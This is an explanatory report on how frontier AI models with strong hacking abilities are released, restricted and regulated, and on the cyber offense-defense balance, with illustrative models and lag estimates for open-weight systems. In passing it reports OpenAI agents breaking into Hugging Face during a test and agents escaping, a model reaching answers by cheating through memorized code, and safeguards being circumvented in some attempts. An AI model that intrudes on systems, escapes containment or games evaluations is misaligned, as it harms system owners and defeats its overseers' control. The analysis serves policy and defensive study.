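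A model's safeguards matter at least as much as its skill. In Anthropic's test of its access tiers, the same model completed none of the attack trials for ordinary users and most of them for approved attack testers. A fair comparison must therefore test models in the form attackers can get. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen partners, its rivals gained no good reason to sell an equally strong model to everyone without safeguards. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gave them a better reason to sell unguarded models, at least ones no more capable than GLM-5.3.

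The argument also applies only to harm that users cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the availability of a rival's model did not reduce the damage. If agents from two developers escape, each developer's agents cause additional accidents, even if the agents are similar.

A developer that argues its model gives attackers little because a rival's equally capable model is already available should apply the same reasoning to defenders, who probably gain little too. The developer can answer that some defenders cannot use the rival's model, perhaps because their employer bans it or they lack the computers to run it. But then the two models are not equally available, and the developer has to check whether some attackers face the same obstacles.

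Anthropic has adopted some precautions against relying too freely on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead. If it decides that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and its justification rests partly on such a comparison, it must publish an analysis of the competition and the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

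### What happens when every developer uses it

In the two-developer game, the marginal-risk argument can be self-fulfilling. If each developer expects the other to release anyway, both release, and each can then point to the other's model as proof that it was right. But if both had withheld their models, attackers would have had neither.

As written, OpenAI's clause avoids this mistake because it requires the company to confirm that a rival has already acted. Anthropic could still make it, because its promise to delay while in the lead lapses once it stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if no competitor has released anything yet.

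Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose every developer considers it harmless to release a model that makes attackers 5% more capable than they are with existing models. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so after ten such releases attackers are 63% more capable.

A fixed baseline prevents rivals' progress from lowering a model's risk rating. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares some weapons-related skills to those of the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels describe fixed abilities, so a model doesn't drop from Critical to High when its rivals catch up. However, the safeguards OpenAI requires at each level can change.

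If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause and kept to it, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because the clause allows this only in response to a less careful rival. But if one developer without such a clause had weaker safeguards, all the others could lower theirs to just above that developer's level, provided they judged that overall risk wouldn't rise.

### Does restraint hand the field to less careful developers?

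Anthropic's main reason for dropping its old promise is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable for a long pause in development. A company that stops training models for a year may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over industry standards. The argument is weaker for a delayed or restricted release, because the company can keep the model, study it and let trusted defenders use it. Anthropic did all of this with Mythos Preview and remained one of the leading developers.

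OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a developer can also survive a short slowdown in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause and the new security rules as a heavy burden. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI did not make any of these measures conditional on what its rivals did, and it still released one of the world's strongest models in September. The slowdown lasted only weeks, though, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a much longer one.

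Every developer also has a motive to believe that its rivals are careless. To argue honestly that its restraint would benefit a less careful developer, a company should be able to name that developer and explain why customers would choose it over another careful company. If Anthropic held back a security model and its customers moved to OpenAI's verified tiers, the public might lose very little safety.

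### Conditions that raise standards

Conditional promises can also make developers more careful. Under the second and third rows of the table, a safety improvement at another company gives Anthropic a reason to improve too. If OpenAI found a cheap way to block many more attacks without inconveniencing defenders, Anthropic would be committed to making a significant effort to match it. The promise to match a single safeguard covers any risk that Anthropic's policy prioritizes and doesn't require a "highly capable" model. But the policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic could argue that the promise doesn't cover safeguards against them.

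OpenAI's clause may give it grounds to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, but does not require it to strengthen them if a rival is more careful.

If two companies each promise to be careful only once the other has proved that it is, both can also keep their promises while doing nothing. One of them has to go first and publish evidence good enough for a competitor to trust. Anthropic hopes that developers will make "legible demonstrations" of their safety, meaning evidence that outsiders can understand and check.

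Outside reviewers could supply such evidence, but Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. It also plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

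A rival would learn more about Anthropic's security models if a reviewer assessed each one before release. The reviewer would still have to report whether the safeguards work without revealing how to get around them.

### Rules that bind every developer

Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers, with similar standards in different countries. Under a law, each company knows that its competitors must meet the same standard, which a conditional promise can't guarantee.

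California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and to summarize its safety policy for the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the *Preparedness Framework* uses. Its top two tiers for cyberattacks closely match OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

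Under this second framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rule makes no exception when a rival releases a model carelessly. So the California law does apply to decisions about releasing security models. But it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company could set a high limit because its competitors have done so.

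The EU has more direct power over releases. The AI Act lets the European Commission require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU, and fine developers that refuse. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But a recall has little effect on open weights that people have already downloaded. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of August 2026.

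CNA reports that the US government had by then settled the details of its own cybersecurity tests for AI models, but the tests are voluntary. A developer that fears bad results or a delay can decline them, so the tests do little to reassure a competitor that is thinking of holding back. The June export controls were binding but applied to only one company.

Developers could agree to delay their strongest security models together, but this might violate antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay could look like an agreement to limit supply. Arguing that the delay improves safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

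Conditional commitments have the advantage that a policy one company writes and publishes alone is not in itself an agreement. Shared technical standards are also easier to defend than shared release dates. For example, developers can agree on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards, as long as each company decides for itself when to release a model.

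## The offense-defense balance: who gains when both sides get better tools

Promises and laws can delay the release of a strong security model, but attackers and defenders will probably both have one eventually. Whether software is safer afterwards depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

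### The balance as a ratio of costs

The concept of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Jervis argued that the security dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because states then feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat a $1 million defense, the ratio is 3 to 1. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

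The same ratio works for cybersecurity if the attacker's goal is, for example, to steal a hospital's patient records instead of to seize territory, but it is much harder to measure. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that cost estimates for attack operations differ by a factor of a million.

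People also disagree about what counts as a gain. In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI made all security work much cheaper. Defenders might save the most money because they spend far more than attackers. But attackers could use the lower prices to attack more often, which might lead to more stolen data but fewer or shorter breakdowns of critical systems. Lohn thinks the question of whether AI favors offense or defense is too broad to have one answer.

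In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries and objects to any claim that cyberspace as a whole favors one side. She subtracts the costs of each side's operations from their value, then compares the two results. The balance depends on the two organizations' skill as well as their technology.

Her main case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on her article, estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it was relatively ineffective. The brief argues that sabotaging machinery often costs more than preventing the sabotage. It attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management.

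If Slayton is right, the same AI model can shift the balance in opposite directions for different pairs of attackers and defenders. A large bank might use an open-weight model to repair its systems and become safer from a criminal gang, while a small water company that never uses the model becomes an easier target for the same gang. General claims about AI and the balance can be useful if they specify how well the defenders manage their systems.

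### Why more spending can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to the balance when both sides spend more. If an attacker always had to spend three times as much as the defender to win, it would need $3 million to beat a $1 million defense and $6 million to beat a $2 million defense. But the ratio can change. In the paper's example of a country building a border wall, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as good. Doubling both sides' spending can therefore favor the defender.

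They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally hard and independently of each other. Attackers get a zero-day whenever they find a flaw that the defenders have missed. If each side finds two flaws, attackers get 1.6 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five flaws, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

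At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives attackers more to use. At high levels, defenders have found nearly every flaw, which leaves little for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

The pattern doesn't appear in every kind of conflict. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. If the attacker launches ten missiles, two get through on average, and if it launches a hundred, twenty get through. When the attacker buys more missiles and the defender buys more interceptors, the attacker keeps gaining because the interceptors can't stop every missile.

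Software is like the wall if finding a flaw reliably leads to a fix, and more like the missiles if many fixes fail. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, a flaw no longer counts as a zero-day once defenders find it. But maintainers may never write a fix, and owners of vulnerable machines may never install it.

### A model with imperfect repair

The following model is this reference's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. It adds imperfect repair to Garfinkel and Dafoe's setup. A set of programs contains *N* flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders find a share *d*. The *fix share*, *f*, is the fraction of the flaws found by defenders that are then repaired on the machines at risk.

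Attackers find *N*·*a* flaws. If the two sides find flaws independently, defenders have also found a share *d* of those and fixed a fraction *f* of that share. Attackers can therefore still use *N*·*a*·(1 − *f*·*d*) flaws.

Now suppose both sides have equally good tools, so *a* and *d* both equal *p*. The table gives the number of usable flaws when *N* is 100.

| Share each side finds (*p*) | Every find fixed (*f* = 1) | *f* = 0.8 | *f* = 0.3 |
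|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 65.7 |

As tools improve on both sides, the number of vulnerabilities attackers can exploit rises and then falls if defenders fix everything they find, which matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction. If defenders fix only 30% of what they find, the number keeps rising.

The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds a share *p* = 1/(2*f*) of all flaws, where *f* is the fix share. With *f* = 0.8, the number starts to decline once each side finds more than 62.5% of all flaws. With *f* = 0.5, the peak is at 100%, so the number never declines. Defenders therefore gain from better tools on both sides only if the fix share is above one half.

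Better tools on both sides may not make defenders safer, even if they fix most of the flaws they find. If both sides go from finding a share *p* of the flaws to finding a larger share *q*, the number of usable flaws drops only if defenders fix more than 1/(*p* + *q*) of the flaws they find. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 requires them to fix more than 71%. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 would require more than 100%, so even defenders who fixed every flaw they found would only be as safe as before.

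These results apply to tools that both sides have. Better tools for defenders alone always reduce the number of usable flaws, though not by much when the fix share is low. With *p* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, defenders who learn to find the last 10% of flaws cut the count from 65.7 to 63. If they instead raise the fix share from 30% to 40%, the count falls to 57.6. So as tools get better at finding flaws, a developer that wants to help defenders should put more of its effort into getting repairs installed.

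### When both sides find the same flaws

Independence is a strong assumption, especially if attackers and defenders use the same AI model. At the other extreme, both find exactly the same flaws, and attackers can use only the *N*·*p*·(1 − *f*) flaws that defenders have found but not fixed.

With *f* = 0.8, the count is now 2, 10 and 18 for the three values of *p*, instead of 9.2, 30 and 25.2. With *f* = 0.3, it is 7, 35 and 63. Overlap always helps defenders in this model, as it does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's. It helps far more when the fix share is high, because knowing about a flaw does not protect anyone who has not installed the fix.

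If both sides find the same flaws, there is also no turning point. Unless defenders fix everything they find, better tools on both sides always give attackers more usable flaws, though fewer than if each side found flaws independently.

Lohn gives an example of why defenders do worse when the two sides' AIs search independently. A superior defending AI finds and deals with a million possible ways in, and an inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand. If each AI's finds are a random draw from a very large pool, the attacker probably has at least one that the defender has missed. But if the better AI finds everything that the weaker one does, the attacker needs an equally good AI to find anything new.

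It is not known which of these is closer to the truth. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have independently found any given flaw that a defender finds. They say that the most sophisticated study of such rediscovery available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively. If he was right, defenders who searched for flaws were mostly repairing ones that no attacker would have used. Automated tools may lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, as Anthropic's reports of growing rediscovery suggest. However, a new model can still find flaws that earlier ones missed. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did so in Firefox.

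### When new code keeps adding flaws

The number of flaws is fixed in the model so far, but programmers keep writing new code. Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code that defenders have to protect. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

Suppose there are 100 flaws at the start, each side finds 10% a year, and the fix share is 0.3. Defenders then remove three flaws a year. If programmers also add three, the total stays at 100, and attackers have 9.7 usable flaws each year. Now suppose both sides get a tool that finds 90% of flaws, and nothing else changes. The number of usable flaws jumps to 65.7 in the first year, then falls to 49.9 in the second and 23.9 in the fifth as defenders repair old flaws. It drops below its original 9.7 only in the twelfth year, and eventually settles at 7.3.

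Defenders can therefore gain in the long run even with a fix share below one half, as long as a flaw left unfixed one year has the same chance of being fixed the next. A machine that nobody updates doesn't meet that condition, so the one-half rule still applies to it.

In this example, if defenders raise the fix share to 0.9 in the same year the tools improve, usable flaws reach only 17.1 and fall to 3.8 a year later. If AI-written code instead raises the number of new flaws from three to four a year, the long-run gain disappears.

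In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but they think the transition will be dangerous. In the model, the danger depends mostly on how quickly defenders can install repairs, and even a better AI model can do little to speed that up if the owners of vulnerable machines do not act. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 of a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that do not. If it is right, the transition could be short for some organizations and last many years for others.

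### Advantages that defenders have

For his CSET study, Lohn collected nine arguments that cybersecurity favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers, and considered how AI might change each one. Several of the defenders' advantages come from owning the systems they defend.

**Defenders have better access to their own code and networks.** A software company can give an AI model its source code, design documents and test results, and can run the model on large computers without hiding the activity. Lohn points out that an attacker inside someone else's network has to use the victim's machines or send data out, and either may expose the attacker.

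This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and search it in private. It may also be shrinking for other software, since OpenAI has offered a model that analyzes compiled programs without their source code. Network owners also may not know everything that is in their networks. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his staff took the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed and secured it.

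**Developers can search new code for flaws before anyone else has it.** Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's programmers repaired it before releasing the code. In such cases the fix share is close to 100% because no user has to install a fix, which avoids the main problem in the model.

Searching for vulnerabilities before release does not protect the old software already on people's machines. Companies under pressure to release a product may also cut the search short, and attackers can keep looking for years after the release with better tools than the developer had.

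**An earlier generation of tools ended up helping defenders.** A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it. When fuzzers became common, security specialists worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing is now a standard way for developers to test their own code. Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen with language models.

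Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives a reason to doubt the comparison. It models the number of new flaws a search finds per week as *C*/*t*^α, where *t* is the number of weeks since the search began and *C* is roughly the number found in the first week. A higher α means the search runs out of new flaws faster. Studies found α to be between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the people who submit flaws to *bug bounty* programs, which pay for reports.

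After a year, a fuzzer with an α of 2 finds new flaws at less than a thousandth of its initial rate, while the human searchers still find them at about a fifth of theirs. Once defenders have run a simple fuzzer for a few months, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer will find almost nothing new. If AI models search more like people, neither side will run out of flaws soon, and defenders may never get close to finding them all.

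Lohn and Jackson conclude that, for a developer testing code before release, a fast search can be more useful than a creative one. They warn that very creative tools could be counterproductive because such tools would keep finding flaws for defenders to manage. But the data predate current AI models and don't show what value of α a model like Mythos Preview would have.

Defenders can replace old code with safer code. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. *Memory-safe* languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors automatically. Rewriting old programs in such a language used to take too many programmers to be practical, but AI models could make it much cheaper. For some programs, developers can also prove mathematically that the code behaves as specified, a method called *formal verification*.

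In the model, a rewrite reduces *N*, the number of flaws that exist, so nobody has to find and repair them one at a time. But a rewrite can also introduce mistakes that a memory-safe language doesn't prevent, such as errors in deciding who may see which data, and users still have to install the new version. Lohn says that only a few small pieces of software and hardware are provably secure so far, but he recommends more funding for formal verification because it would protect against the worst case, in which AI becomes very good at discovering new flaws.

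**Defenders can remove what attackers might reach.** A system's *attack surface* is all the parts that an attacker can try to exploit. An organization can reduce it by uninstalling unused programs, switching off unneeded features, or disconnecting a machine from the internet. It doesn't have to know whether the removed code contained flaws. In the table's bottom right cell, halving *N* cuts the number of usable flaws from 65.7 to about 33. To achieve the same through repairs alone, defenders would have to raise the fix share from 30% to about 71%.

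Attack-surface reduction is especially promising for organizations that are bad at installing updates, because disabled features don't need them. Lohn suggests AI could help by making some connections unnecessary. For example, a power station with a capable model on site might no longer need remote access over the internet, and a smartphone might contact fewer outside services.

AI could just as easily enlarge the attack surface. Companies are adding AI assistants to many products, and attackers can manipulate these assistants. An assistant that can read all of an organization's files or control all of its machinery is an attractive target. Lohn also warns against removing manual controls. If nobody at a power station can run it by hand, the operators can't easily disconnect its computers during an attack.

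### Advantages that attackers have

**Attackers need only one way in**, while defenders have to protect everything. Of the 100 flaws in the model, nine usable ones may serve an attacker almost as well as 65. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank where Scharre works, lists this among attackers' historical advantages. It says that AI has traditionally helped defenders compensate by automating more of their work, but that new models may help attackers disproportionately. One reason it gives is the rising cost of running the most capable models. That cost is higher for a defender who has to check every program than for an attacker who can choose a few.

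An intruder usually has to get past several protections, such as a firewall, an antivirus program and staff who watch for stolen data. Security specialists call this layering *defense in depth*. If four independent layers each stop 80% of attempts, 0.16% of attempts get through all four.

AI may weaken this protection by letting attackers make many more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.16% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders must cut the success rate of each attempt to a tenth to keep the number of intrusions the same. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn thought that AI could help defenders add and monitor more layers. By the end of the year he was more worried. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of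 Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an article in which he warns that defense in depth may fail against adaptive attackers operating at scale.

Attackers lose little when an exploit fails, because they can usually try another. When they search a copy of a program on their own computers for flaws, nobody notices their failures.

On a live network, though, each attempt might raise an alarm. Lohn and Jackson calculate the effect for *phishing*, in which attackers send deceptive messages to an organization's staff. Sending more messages makes it more likely that somebody clicks, but also that somebody reports the campaign. At click and reporting rates typical of ordinary phishing, an attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed.

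Lohn and Jackson then suppose that an AI writes messages as convincing as those a skilled person tailors to a particular victim. The attacker's best chance of success rises to 84%, with only nine messages. If automatic filters also improve, from catching 1% of messages to catching 25%, that chance drops back to 28%, with two messages. They treat these rates as rough assumptions and call the improved filter optimistic. But the example shows that better detection can cancel out a large improvement in attack, because each failed attempt again carries a high risk of exposing the attacker.

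Defenders can increase the penalty for failure in other ways, too. Lohn mentions locking an account after several wrong passwords, slowing down suspicious connections, and requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files. These measures remove much of an AI attacker's speed advantage while delaying legitimate users only slightly.

**Attackers don't have to keep anything running.** A hospital can't install a repair that might shut down its patient records, but an attacker usually doesn't care whether an exploit crashes the machine. Lohn cites a faulty 2024 security update from CrowdStrike that grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. In the contest that Balassone and colleagues ran, many of the AI agents' repairs also knocked out working services.

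Defenders also need more approvals than attackers do. Lohn notes that an attacker can load a new AI tool onto a classified government network without asking anyone, while the network's defenders may wait a long time for permission to install theirs.

AI could reduce this disadvantage by testing repairs more thoroughly before anyone installs them. Lohn thinks developers should get more recognition for models that do simple tasks without mistakes, such as writing patches and adjusting settings. Developers now get more credit for surprising new abilities, which are more useful to attackers. He expects AI to make systems harder to attack overall, provided it works reliably and new flaws do not appear faster than defenders can deal with them.

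Defenders also have more delay to eliminate than attackers do. In Lohn and Jackson's model of the race between patching and attack, the share of machines that are unpatched and open to a working exploit peaks at 41%, 55 days after the flaw becomes public. A year later it is still 8.5%. The model covers only flaws that become public before a patch exists, which made up 22% of those in their data.

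They then speed up each part separately. Writing patches instantly makes little difference, because installing them takes much longer. Writing exploits instantly makes things much worse, and the exploit-writing results of 2026 suggest that AI models are moving in that direction. Even with instant exploits, though, installing patches five times faster would leave machines exposed for much less time than in 2022.

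Part of the delay is technical, because many systems have to restart to install an update. Lohn recommends funding for *live patching*, which repairs a program while it is running. It already exists for the Linux kernel. Live patching would help a hospital whose servers can't go offline, but an administrator who doesn't trust the patch will still want to test it first.

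## How long defenders have the stronger models to themselves

Defenders gain most reliably from better tools that attackers do not have yet. Anthropic therefore tried to give defenders a *head start* with Claude Mythos Preview, meaning a period between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting its equal. The argument for a head start has four premises:

1. Other developers will soon have the same capability, whatever the leading developer does.
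2. Attackers lack it in the meantime.
3. Defenders can turn the time into installed fixes.
4. The software stays safer once attackers have caught up.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If no other developer were close, the leader could keep its model private and nobody would have to hurry. If attackers already had an equally good model, restricting the new one would mainly inconvenience defenders. The defenders' head start would also be wasted if fixes never reached the machines at risk, or if new flaws soon replaced the old ones.

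The claim that rivals are close behind is in tension with the claim that attackers are not, because attackers may get their model from a rival. Defenders can do little with a gap of one week, and if the gap is ten years, there is little reason to rush a dangerous model out to anyone. The argument for giving defenders a model early is strongest when the gap is measured in months, as it has been by most measures.

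### When a rival developer caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached similar results on some tests by the end of the month. On those tests, Anthropic's lead over its main rival lasted about three weeks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both models' gains in cyber capability among the largest since the institute began testing.

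The lead was longer in writing exploits. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing center, compares several models with their outer safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the available capabilities and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, far too large a difference to be chance. GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of 285 hacking puzzles, but a gap that small could be chance. OpenAI reported a perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra on September 1, so the company took at most 21 weeks to pass Mythos Preview in writing exploits.

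Either figure supports the premise that others would soon have the capability, but neither establishes what attackers had, because OpenAI also put safeguards around its models. The date when somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model matters more for attackers.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimates the gap by testing an open-weight model, finding a leading closed model that did about equally well, and counting the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on a smaller number of simulated networks.

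CAISI statistically estimates each model's ability from its successes on tasks of varying difficulty. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. In an earlier comparison of combined scores, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the best models.

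| Open-weight model | Tests | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
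| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated networks | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | The frontier of about August 2025 | About 8 months |

AISI estimates overall that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. The estimate excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on the simulated networks, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not tune its test setup for them.

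Public tests may have the opposite bias, because a model may have seen the answers in training. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview 89.6%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The private test may just be harder, but the wider gap is a reason not to rely on public scores alone.

All these estimates are also backward-looking, because they give the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched. After a sudden jump, the newest closed model may stay ahead for longer. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview only after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027.

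Officials expected open models to catch up sooner. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes Andrew Strait of AISI as saying in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Counting from April, that lag would mean open models matched those systems between September and November.

### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the skills that spread first

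On one test, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview even earlier. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own trials, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues, who ran the trials, conclude that the models Anthropic had been preparing for have arrived.

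*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once in an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models begin to make the same progress with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as GPT-5.2 at long attacks, open-weight models are about eight months behind closed ones in this area. If it is more capable, the gap is shorter.

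A month before GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had shown almost the reverse pattern. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best models averaged 20. Yet it completed AISI's 32-step company network in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Its best attempt put it less than four months behind Mythos Preview, but its average of 17 steps was about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older than Kimi K3.

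An attacker can download both open-weight models, so the relevant gap for each skill is between the leading closed models and whichever open-weight model is best at that skill.

Training methods may explain part of the unevenness. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and got all its gains from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice security tasks, even though the company calls these skills "emergent". A computer can immediately check whether an input crashes a program or an exploit works, so a model can practice on thousands of these tasks. A long intrusion gives such clear feedback only after many steps. The two models came only two months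 apart, so a gap that depends on this kind of training can close quickly.

Some of the apparent catching up may come from memorization. Pogorelec reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. The memorized code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Closed models also use memorized code, so it is unclear whether memorization makes the gap look longer or shorter. Either way, these results are a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would search a bank's private code.

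### Leaks and copying

Attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can get into a restricted model. One careless account holder is enough, and each new partner makes it more likely that there is one. If each organization had a 1% chance per month of losing control of an account (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss in a month would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic's program grew by about that much between April and June.

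A stolen account is less useful to an attacker than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account. OpenAI requires some users to log in with a physical security key, which reduces the risk of account theft but does not stop an authorized user from misusing the model.

A rival developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of the first model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If true, the copying was fast, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only about two months earlier.

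People disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation can copy. A White House memorandum of April 23 said models distilled without authorization look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this used to be true but no longer always is, and gives the security skills of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

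The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. That is plausible, because a developer copying a model this way can learn only from the answers it gets. Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public, and the models it did sell were supposed to block most exploit writing, so a copier would have had few good examples. Restricted access may therefore delay copying as well as direct misuse. But a developer can also train the missing skill without copying, as Z.ai appears to have done with GLM-5.3.

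### How far safeguards extend the head start

If safeguards work, a developer can sell a model to everyone without ending defenders' head start. OpenAI's tests suggest that safeguards are improving, although Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to get around its restrictions.

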